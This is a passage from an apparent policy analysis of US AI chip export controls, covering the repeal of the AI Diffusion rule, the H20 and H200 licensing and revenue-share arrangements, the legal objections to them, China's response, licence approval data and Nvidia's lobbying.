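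Other companies could apply for approval one country at a time. BIS confirmed in its published Q&A on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that approved operators' chips would not count against the host country's allowance. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as all its ordinary licence holders combined.

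In return, operators had to meet security standards similar to those for sensitive US government data, report their chips to BIS twice a year and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips. Applicants for single-country approval also had to explain how they would show that chips had stayed in that country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered signals from secure servers nearby, since a fast reply means a chip can't be far away. This was an early mention in US rules of location checks, which Nvidia later opposed as a government mandate.

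### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it, so a country that obtained the weights of a leading American model could use it without training its own. BIS required a licence to send any country the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It would by default refuse licences for recipients based outside the top group.

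The control on closed model weights started at models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the threshold could rise. It exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This avoided pointlessly guarding a closed model when anyone could download an equally good one. Progress in open models, including Chinese ones, would therefore have steadily narrowed the control.

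Middle-group countries could still have reached that threshold under the country allowances. At 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, 49,900 H100s perform about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. But the allowances would have made it hard for such a country to keep up as leading developers moved to much larger clusters. The rule directly barred approved operators from training controlled models outside the top group without permission, although they could fine-tune existing ones within limits and run them for users.

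### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia had a lot at stake because it earned more from sales abroad than in the United States. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, published a statement attacking the rule on the day BIS released it.

Finkle complained that the rule would restrict "mainstream" computing, including technology already found in gaming PCs. In a press statement quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, he also objected to controls on "everyday" data-centre equipment. He was mostly wrong about gaming. Nvidia's fastest gaming cards do exceed the 4,800 TPP limit, but the rule let sellers send chips to the middle group without a licence if the chips weren't designed or marketed for data centres. Sellers could even send these chips to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead.

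His argument about data centres was stronger. By 2025 plenty of ordinary companies were buying H100s, and the rule made the chip a controlled product everywhere. The exception for small orders would have covered most of those buyers, though with more paperwork. Some supporters of the rule thought this exception was too generous. Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the limit, and a smuggler could have tried to split a large purchase among several seemingly unrelated companies.

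Finkle's second complaint was that officials had drafted more than 200 pages "in secret and without proper legislative review". *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, instead describes the rule as the product of "a broad interagency process". Both descriptions can be true, because officials can consult other agencies without consulting the public. BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply, partly so that they could comment, and the Federal Register (2025) records 67 comments.

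A second article in Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule beforehand without success, so the rule didn't take Nvidia by surprise. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the Commerce Department again relied on the 2018 export control act to skip prior notice and comment when the Trump administration replaced the rule in November 2026. The complaint about secrecy, if fair, therefore applies to both administrations.

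The most serious objection was that the rule would weaken American companies against foreign competitors. Finkle accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes" and said the rule would squander America's technological advantage. John Neuffer, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that American chipmakers would lose strategic markets.

BIS tried to use the rule to discourage foreign companies from turning to Chinese chips. A foreign company that wanted American chips in very large numbers could become an approved operator only if it gave up advanced Chinese ones. This incentive is strong as long as Nvidia's chips are much better than Huawei's and Huawei has few to spare. But it has no effect on a buyer that can't get approval in a country that has used up its allowance. AMD's chips fell under the same limits, so that buyer's obvious remaining supplier would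 have been Chinese.

The agency also said that a three-year roadmap would give industry predictability, but it declined to set allowances beyond 2027. A government planning data centres to last ten or fifteen years would have had good reason to consider a second supplier. Nvidia's argument is strongest on this point, though it supports larger allowances and a longer timetable at least as well as it supports having no limits.

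### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (13 May 2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to formally repeal and replace it.

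The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three pieces of guidance that BIS issued the same day. One warned of the possible consequences of letting Chinese companies use American chips to train AI models. Another advised companies on how to spot and prevent diversion. The third dealt with advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, under a rule that forbids people to deal in products they know were made or shipped in breach of export controls. BIS was concerned that this might be true of Huawei's chips, so using them could be an offence. The administration was loosening limits on Nvidia's sales while warning customers away from its main Chinese rival.

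The repeal then stalled. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. Meanwhile, the text of the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, and in January 2026 BIS amended a paragraph of it to open the way for H200 sales to China.

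Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into the status of the announcement. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that its press release was only the first step in a longer process. GAO replied that a definite order to enforcement staff was not a preliminary step. The decision didn't oblige BIS to start enforcing the caps, but it meant companies had spent a year relying on a press release that contradicted a rule still in effect.

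This arrangement may have weakened the controls in practice. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences before then, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

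A gap in the controls could have opened because of how the diffusion rule was worded. The 2023 controls had required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The diffusion rule kept this as a separate requirement only for slower chips, because its new worldwide licence requirement already covered the fastest. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was no longer obvious which provision covered a sale of Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia.

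### What replaced the rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 finally repealed the country allowances, the small-order exception, the scheme for approved data-centre operators and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept the old framework's worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology and its exception for shipping chips to factories for manufacturing.

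Most middle-group countries gained a lot. Poland, for example, no longer has an allowance, and its companies can buy American AI chips without a licence as long as they don't use them in prohibited ways. BIS restored the older licence requirements for countries covered in 2023, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that BIS added Malaysia and the four other countries because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there.

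For a Malaysian company, the new rule is in some ways stricter than the diffusion rule, which would have let it buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS would have presumed approval for larger orders until Malaysia reached its allowance. Now the company needs a licence for any number, and BIS decides case by case. But the new rule has no fixed ceiling, so a company that BIS trusts could get more chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed.

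The new rule also depends much more on who uses the chips. It counts computing power as "significant" when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country, and it counts linked data centres together. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Gayed (2026) calculates in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that this period ends on 17 February 2027. Gayed calls the repeal one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, a description that fits Poland better than Malaysia.

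### How much Nvidia's opposition mattered

Nvidia asked for a "return" to the policies of Trump's first term, and four months later the Trump administration dropped the rule. The evidence that Nvidia got it repealed is fairly weak.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied the Biden administration and lost, so the change of government mattered more than the quality of their arguments. But it didn't make repeal certain. In January 2025, Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating officials under Trump, and advised clients to prepare for the rule. Nvidia's campaign probably helped persuade the new administration to give up a tool it had inherited. BIS's complaints about innovation and red tape resemble Finkle's, but nearly any company opposing a regulation would have used similar words.

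BIS's other main reason was the harm to diplomatic relations, which Finkle had not raised. Morrison Foerster describes protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Riyadh at the start of a tour of Gulf states that wanted very large numbers of American chips. He was there to make deals, and country caps would have been awkward for him even if Nvidia had not opposed them.

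The administration was also willing to hurt Nvidia. In April 2025, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule, it required the company to get a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia's lobbying failed to prevent that restriction, which makes it doubtful that its lobbying was decisive in May.

The replacement exempts American-owned buyers in the five added countries, though sellers have a reporting duty. This greatly benefits Microsoft and Oracle, which the old rule would have barred from placing more than 7% of their computing power in any one of those countries. Nvidia can sell to them without permission, but it now needs permission to supply their local competitors, some of which were fast-growing Nvidia customers.

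## The H20, the H200 and the government's share of revenue

The Trump administration handled sales to China separately from the diffusion rule, which it was dropping at the time. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20. By August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved the much faster H200 for a 25% share. Neither chip has earned Nvidia much in China since then, largely because the Chinese government didn't want its companies to buy them.

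### The H20 ban and its reversal

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The final charge was lower than in that headline, at $4.5 billion, or about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It covered H20s Nvidia had already made and parts it had committed to buy. Nvidia had designed the chip for China, so it had few other customers. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice.

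The government granted no licences for months, so the licence requirement was in effect a ban. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China agreed to resume supplying rare-earth magnets.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the original restriction. If the H20's memory bandwidth made it dangerous in April, it was still dangerous in July. The administration could reply that American weapons need those magnets, so it was trading one security interest for another. But that would make the control a bargaining tool, and China could get other controls lifted if it had something Washington wanted badly enough.

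### The 15% arrangement

On 11 August 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chips sold in China under licence. He said he had asked for 20% and Jensen Huang had bargained him down. The government very rarely takes a cut of the sales it licenses.

The White House press secretary said the next day that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and legality of the revenue-sharing arrangement. At the end of the month, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had not published a regulation codifying the requirement, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also warned in a securities filing that a request for part of its revenue could expose it to litigation.

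The arrangement would presumably have worked like a royalty, with Nvidia selling the chips, recording the revenue and sending 15% of it to the government. But no published rule specified when Nvidia had to pay, which revenue counted or what would happen if it didn't pay.

Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" problems eased. The government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. The problems didn't ease, and Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under these licences in its annual report for fiscal 2026. The government's share of that would have been about $9 million.

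### Why the administration approved the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Press reports attributed the decision partly to Huawei's progress. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted one of these reports in a letter to Lutnick. White House officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system that uses Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

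The committee objected that Huawei achieves such results by linking ever larger numbers of less capable chips. CloudMatrix contains 384 Ascend chips and the NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell chips, so Huawei needs more than five chips for each of Nvidia's. The difference may not matter to a customer who has the system installed and enough electricity to run it. But if Huawei can make only a limited number of chips, using five times as many per system greatly reduces the number of systems it can build. Comparing single systems therefore makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is in total computing power.

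When the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the decision, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a more general reason. He argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should change as technology does and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

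### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. To qualify for case-by-case review of a sale to China or Macau, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

- The chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- The computing power exported to China and Macau in the form of that chip is no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same form.
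- The exports won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The chips aren't for military use, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely.
- An independent American laboratory tests the chips in the United States before they leave.

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well within both technical limits. AMD's MI325X is only just within them. Its commonly reported speed of about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of 20,912, and its memory bandwidth is about 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set the limits so that AMD's chip would qualify.

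The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't use the policy to export a new chip designed just under the limit, as it did with earlier limits in 2022 and 2023. Without this restriction, a new chip could be almost a third faster than the H200 and still qualify with a TPP below 21,000. The volume cap would also block a chip made only for China, because it limits exports to half of a chip's American sales, and such a chip would have none.

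The H200 cap is based on all American sales of the chip from its first deliveries in 2024 until the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s in the United States over that time, it could export up to 1 million to China, even if American customers had since switched entirely to Blackwell. The cap ensures that China gets fewer H200s in total than the United States has bought, but China could still buy more of them than the United States in a given year.

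The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS said in its press release that the tests verify "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory only to confirm technical specifications such as speed, memory and bandwidth. The tests can detect a chip that is faster than the exporter declared, but they can't show who will use the chip or for what.

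BIS relies mostly on paperwork for that. Nvidia has to collect a description of the buyer's screening procedures and security, and a list of planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A Chinese cloud company may not give the weights of models trained on the chips to users not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely check what exporters certify, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and American officials can't freely inspect a data centre in China.

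### How the tariff collects 25%

The rule doesn't mention the 25% share. The government collects it through a tariff, which applies only because of the route the rule requires the chips to take.

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, so the shortest route to a Chinese customer would avoid the United States. But only exports from the United States get case-by-case review, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from other countries. The testing condition also requires the chips to be in the United States. The government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

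A licensed H200 therefore travels as follows:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The importer brings it into the United States and pays customs 25% of its declared value.
3. A laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to the Chinese customer named in the licence.

The tariff differs from a share of revenue because it depends on the value declared at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. The table shows what the government would receive from a $1 billion order. The $600 million value in the last row is hypothetical.

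| Arrangement | Amount charged on | Government receives | Nvidia keeps, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of H20 revenue | $1 billion | $150 million | $850 million |
| 25% of H200 revenue, as announced | $1 billion | $250 million | $750 million |
| 25% tariff, chips declared at full price | $1 billion | $250 million | $750 million |
| 25% tariff, chips declared at a lower value | $600 million | $150 million | $850 million |

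This may be why the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* described the government's share as "up to" 25% of revenue.

Nvidia (2026) told investors in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and didn't expect to. It can afford to absorb the cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so if the H200 is typical, a $1 billion order costs about $250 million to fill. The tariff would cut the gross profit on that order by a third, from $750 million to $500 million, leaving a margin of 50%.

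The tariff also puts the importer at risk, because it must be paid when the chips enter the United States, before anyone knows whether China will let them in. Under the 15% arrangement, Nvidia would have owed money only on completed sales.

### The legal objections

The Constitution bans export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, which the government had called a fee for using ports. The Court accepted that the government could charge exporters for services, but held that a charge based on the cargo's value didn't match the services each exporter used.

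Nvidia's payments are also percentages of value, but they are much larger, far too large to be seen as the cost of handling a licence. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that BIS was due to receive $235 million in that year's spending package. The 25% share of a single $1 billion order would exceed that.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately forbids charging any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application.

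Trump presented the 15% payment as his condition for approving the sales, which suggests that Nvidia could not have refused and still received the licences. The government could argue that Nvidia agreed to the arrangement and that a contract isn't a tax, but the lack of a real choice weakens that defence.

The government has a better defence against the export-tax objection because H20s could go directly from Taiwan to China. A chip that never enters the United States is hardly "exported from any State", even though American export controls cover it. But this doesn't help with the ban on licence fees, which applies wherever the goods are. To get around that ban, the government would have to argue that a share of later sales is different from a fee for considering an application. The ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad, so a court could easily disagree.

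The import tariff avoids most of these problems. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Trump imposed the chip tariff under that section in January 2026. The importer pays customs when the chips arrive, so the payment is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee.

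A challenger would argue that the tariff is in effect a tax on exports, because these chips enter the United States only to be sent abroad. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips bound for China. US customs law also normally refunds nearly all the duty on goods that leave the country, so the tariff raises money from Chinese sales only if the government withholds that refund. And by bringing the chips to the United States, the government has given up the defence that they are not exported from a state, since an H200 flown from an American laboratory to China plainly is.

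The tariff is still much easier to defend than the 15% arrangement, which had no published legal basis. The government also benefits from Nvidia's weak incentive to sue. Nvidia has the clearest reason to sue of any company, because it says it bears the cost, but if it won, the administration might stop granting licences.

### Whether payment answers the security objection

Critics of the sales point out that a payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to China's military. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, said in August 2025 that taking a share of revenue would set a bad precedent by giving the government an incentive to grant licences.

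The day after BIS issued its January rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could supercharge its AI and military ambitions. These views are consistent, since someone who thinks China is behind mainly because it lacks chips will worry most about selling it more of them.

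The administration argues that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, Axios reported, and it relies on the licence conditions to deal with any remaining risk. It treats the payment as a separate benefit to the public and doesn't claim that the money reduces the risk. This position is coherent, but the security case then depends entirely on the gap between these chips and the latest ones, and on conditions that BIS will find hard to check inside China.

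A tax can reduce a risk by raising the price enough to discourage buyers, but this one doesn't seem to have done that. Nvidia says it hasn't been able to charge Chinese customers more, so the tax comes out of its profits. The tax also weakens one of Nvidia's arguments for selling to China, that the sales help pay for its research, because the government takes a large part of the money the company could have spent on it.

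Moolenaar's worry about incentives is reasonable in principle, but the sums have been too small to matter much to the federal budget. The government may care more about announcing that it got something in return, an incentive that exists even when it receives little money.

### Beijing's response

According to Nvidia, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 and restricted sales that the US government had licensed. Nvidia partly blames members of Congress, saying that China publicly questioned the chip's security after they proposed bills to make certain functions mandatory in chips. It says these questions deterred customers even though none of the bills had become law.

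Nvidia also told investors about a Chinese government plan that endorses new standards for AI chips in new and renovated data centres. The standards measure computing performance per watt of power and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would score poorly on the second measure, because Nvidia cut its computing speed to satisfy American rules but left its memory fast. It can perform about 37 operations for each byte it reads from memory (148 trillion operations per second divided by 4 trillion bytes per second), while the H200 can perform about 206. China could use such a standard to exclude chips weakened to satisfy American rules, without naming Nvidia or banning American products.

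The H200 was a better chip, but Beijing restricted it as well. On the day BIS issued the January rule, a Bloomberg newswire headline quoted David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In February, Nvidia received its first H200 licence and told investors it didn't know whether China would allow any imports. In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and parts it no longer expected to sell.

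China later let some of the chips in. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, although Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Beijing seems to have been rationing the chips rather than banning them, allowing enough purchases to relieve Chinese companies' severe shortage of computing power without giving Nvidia back a market that Beijing wants for Chinese chipmakers.

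The Chinese government often restricted chip sales more tightly than the United States did, though the administration had planned for China to want more chips than Washington would allow. According to Nvidia's filings, the United States granted licences for both the H20 and the H200, China restricted the sales, and Nvidia was left with stock it couldn't sell.

### What BIS approved

Export licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish records of applications from Nvidia and AMD, using a provision of the 2018 act that permits disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000.

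Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals covered exports from December 2025 to May 2026 and included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 608,000 |
| **Total** | **879,868** |

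BIS approved about 26% of the chips that companies had asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly". That is a reasonable inference, but the approval rate also depends on how many chips companies request. If Nvidia and AMD had asked for twice as many chips and received the same number, the rate would have been about 13%, making BIS look stricter.

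In about six months, BIS approved nearly 18 times as many H200s for China as the AI Diffusion rule's basic allowance would have given a country such as Poland over three years. That allowance was about 49,900 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. At roughly $27,000 each, a commonly reported price for an H200 in China, the approved chips would have been worth about $24 billion. Nvidia told investors that its licences covered "small amounts", which is true only in comparison with its sales elsewhere.

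Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, was most concerned about who the buyers were. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all four companies named in the table are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

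The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, so officials didn't ignore the designation in every case. The list doesn't by itself prohibit exports. The January rule uses BIS's own definition of a military end user, which a company on the Pentagon's list may not meet. This may explain how BIS could legally approve the sales, but it does little to reassure anyone who thinks the Pentagon is right about these companies.

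Mast also objected to two smaller firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he described as suspected fronts for smuggling. The *New York Times* had found empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Mast raised BIS approval of sales to them only as a possibility, but Forkast, citing Reuters, had reported in July that BIS cleared Maginfra and a subsidiary of the telecoms company ZTE to receive H200s. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. If so, the ratings can't have helped officials tell riskier buyers from safer ones.

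Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused BIS of approving licences "with little scrutiny". BIS answered that several agencies consult on each decision. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

### What Nvidia shipped

Most of the approved chips apparently didn't reach customers. Nvidia's accounts and official statements allow a rough count.

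| Period | H200 sales to China under licence |
|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | None |
| As of 11 May 2026 | Licence records describe the shipments as "approved, not shipped" |
| May to July 2026 | Less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million |
| August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion, including any other licensed Hopper products |
| From November 2026 | None planned |

In July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports had begun but amounted to "very few" chips, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Sales then rose sharply to $2.4 billion, but this was only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

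Nvidia had sold less than $3.3 billion of H200s to China under licence by late October. At $27,000 each, that is at most about 122,000 chips, roughly a seventh of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD by May. The government's 25% share would have been at most about $820 million.

Kress announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, acknowledged that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, attributed the low sales to Beijing's refusal to authorise imports. Any of these factors could have contributed to the decision.

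AsiaOne's story also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, about five times the licensed sales Nvidia had reported. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sales yet, some may have come through other channels, or the estimate may be too high.

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. If the stock exists and Nvidia shipped it under licence, most of the approved chips have already left the United States, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping wouldn't bring them back. Beijing could then release them to the mainland buyers named in the licences whenever it wanted more computing power.

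## How Nvidia lobbied Congress and the White House

President Trump and a few officials decided what to do about the H20 and H200 chips without a vote in Congress, so Nvidia had few people to persuade. Nvidia had done little lobbying for a company of its size before 2025, but it built a large Washington operation within a year. In December 2025 Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, Senator Banks's bill to put American chip buyers first, as Nvidia had wanted. A year later Nvidia was close to losing a second contest, over the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

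### What Nvidia spent

Companies that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter. They give their total spending to the nearest $10,000 and list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to break down the spending by subject. A filing can therefore show that Nvidia lobbied on chip exports without showing how much it spent on that lobbying.

Nvidia's reported lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold, from about $640,000 in 2024 to $4.97 million in 2025, according to Pritchard (2026) in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*. In *Brian Mast*, an article retelling a CBS News investigation, Turner (2026) puts Nvidia's lobbying staff at 34, up from 4 in 2022.

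These sums are still small for Nvidia, which made $4.97 million in revenue about every 12 minutes in fiscal 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which opposed Nvidia on the GAIN AI Act, have spent more on lobbying than Nvidia for years.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) described a larger effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. It reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade association for American chipmakers. But the association accounts for only a small part of the total.

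| Lobbying in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's own team | $4.97 million |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | $1.8 million |
| Rest of the CBS total | about $3.7 million |
| **CBS total** | **nearly $10.5 million** |

Pritchard found that the filings don't show where the remaining $3.7 million comes from. CBS may have counted other companies or a longer period. The $6.8 million from Nvidia and the association is a safer figure, though even that overstates lobbying over China, because the association also lobbies on matters such as tax credits for American chip factories.

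Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC* reports that the company is also setting up a political action committee and has told employees that Congress's decisions over the coming years could substantially affect the AI industry. A company can't give its own money to candidates for Congress, but its committee can collect voluntary donations from employees and give each candidate up to $5,000 per election.

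The lobbying filings are a poor guide to the contacts that probably mattered most. Employees have to register as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20% of their working time over three months on lobbying. A chief executive can therefore dine with the president and call cabinet members without being listed as a lobbyist.

### Tim Teter and the trade association

Teter joined Nvidia in 2017 and has long sat on the association's board. The association's members include Nvidia's competitors, such as AMD and Intel, so its support can make a position look like the whole industry's. In January 2025 it urged the Biden administration not to rush out the AI Diffusion rule during a change of presidents and to leave the decision to Trump.

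Turner reports that a former official of the association accused Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, of co-opting it to fight stricter controls, and that a former official of an industry group called him an "aggressive attack dog". Turner names neither critic. Other chipmakers also wanted to sell to China, so the association would probably have opposed many of the controls without Teter. It is harder for an outsider to check whether he made the association more aggressive.

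A trade association can also oppose a bill even when its members' private views are less clear. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in his Chip Security Act, which the industry opposed, were technically doable. Nvidia could consistently believe that tracking is possible and that requiring it is a bad idea. But its private view would have been useful to lawmakers who were hearing that the bill was unworkable.

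Three people with knowledge of Teter's communications told CBS that he also spoke to senior administration officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Even if that describes only his busiest periods, very few companies have that much contact with the department that regulates them.

Jensen Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that Tim Teter ran export compliance, customer checks and relations with government agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). A company's negotiator benefits from understanding the regulations in detail, but this arrangement made the executive who argued for more sales responsible for stopping the ones that broke the rules.

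His access had limits. When he asked enforcement officials at BIS about their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him that information.

### How Chinese companies edited the draft H200 conditions

Teter gave his own interview to the House committees on 2 December. That evening, the Republicans on the Foreign Affairs Committee published a summary, House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). It gives this account of how officials and companies discussed the security conditions for selling the H200 to China:

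1. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter a draft of the conditions.
2. Teter shared the draft with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps with Tencent and Baidu. The Chinese companies suggested edits.
3. Teter combined their comments into a single position.
4. At Kessler's request, he joined a call between US government agencies and told them what the Chinese companies wanted.

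The committee's Republicans titled this account "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions". The title overstates the account, which doesn't identify the edits or show that BIS accepted any of them.

According to the summary, Teter said he was helping Kessler. There is a reasonable case for asking buyers about draft conditions, because a condition that no buyer could meet would amount to a ban. BIS might have wanted to identify any such condition before it finished the draft.

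The method is harder to defend because the companies buying the chips were editing conditions meant to protect the United States from their own misuse of those chips. BIS also communicated with the buyers through Nvidia, which would earn money only if they found the terms acceptable. BIS issued the January rule without first seeking public comment, so American chip buyers and critics of the sales had no similar opportunity to propose changes.

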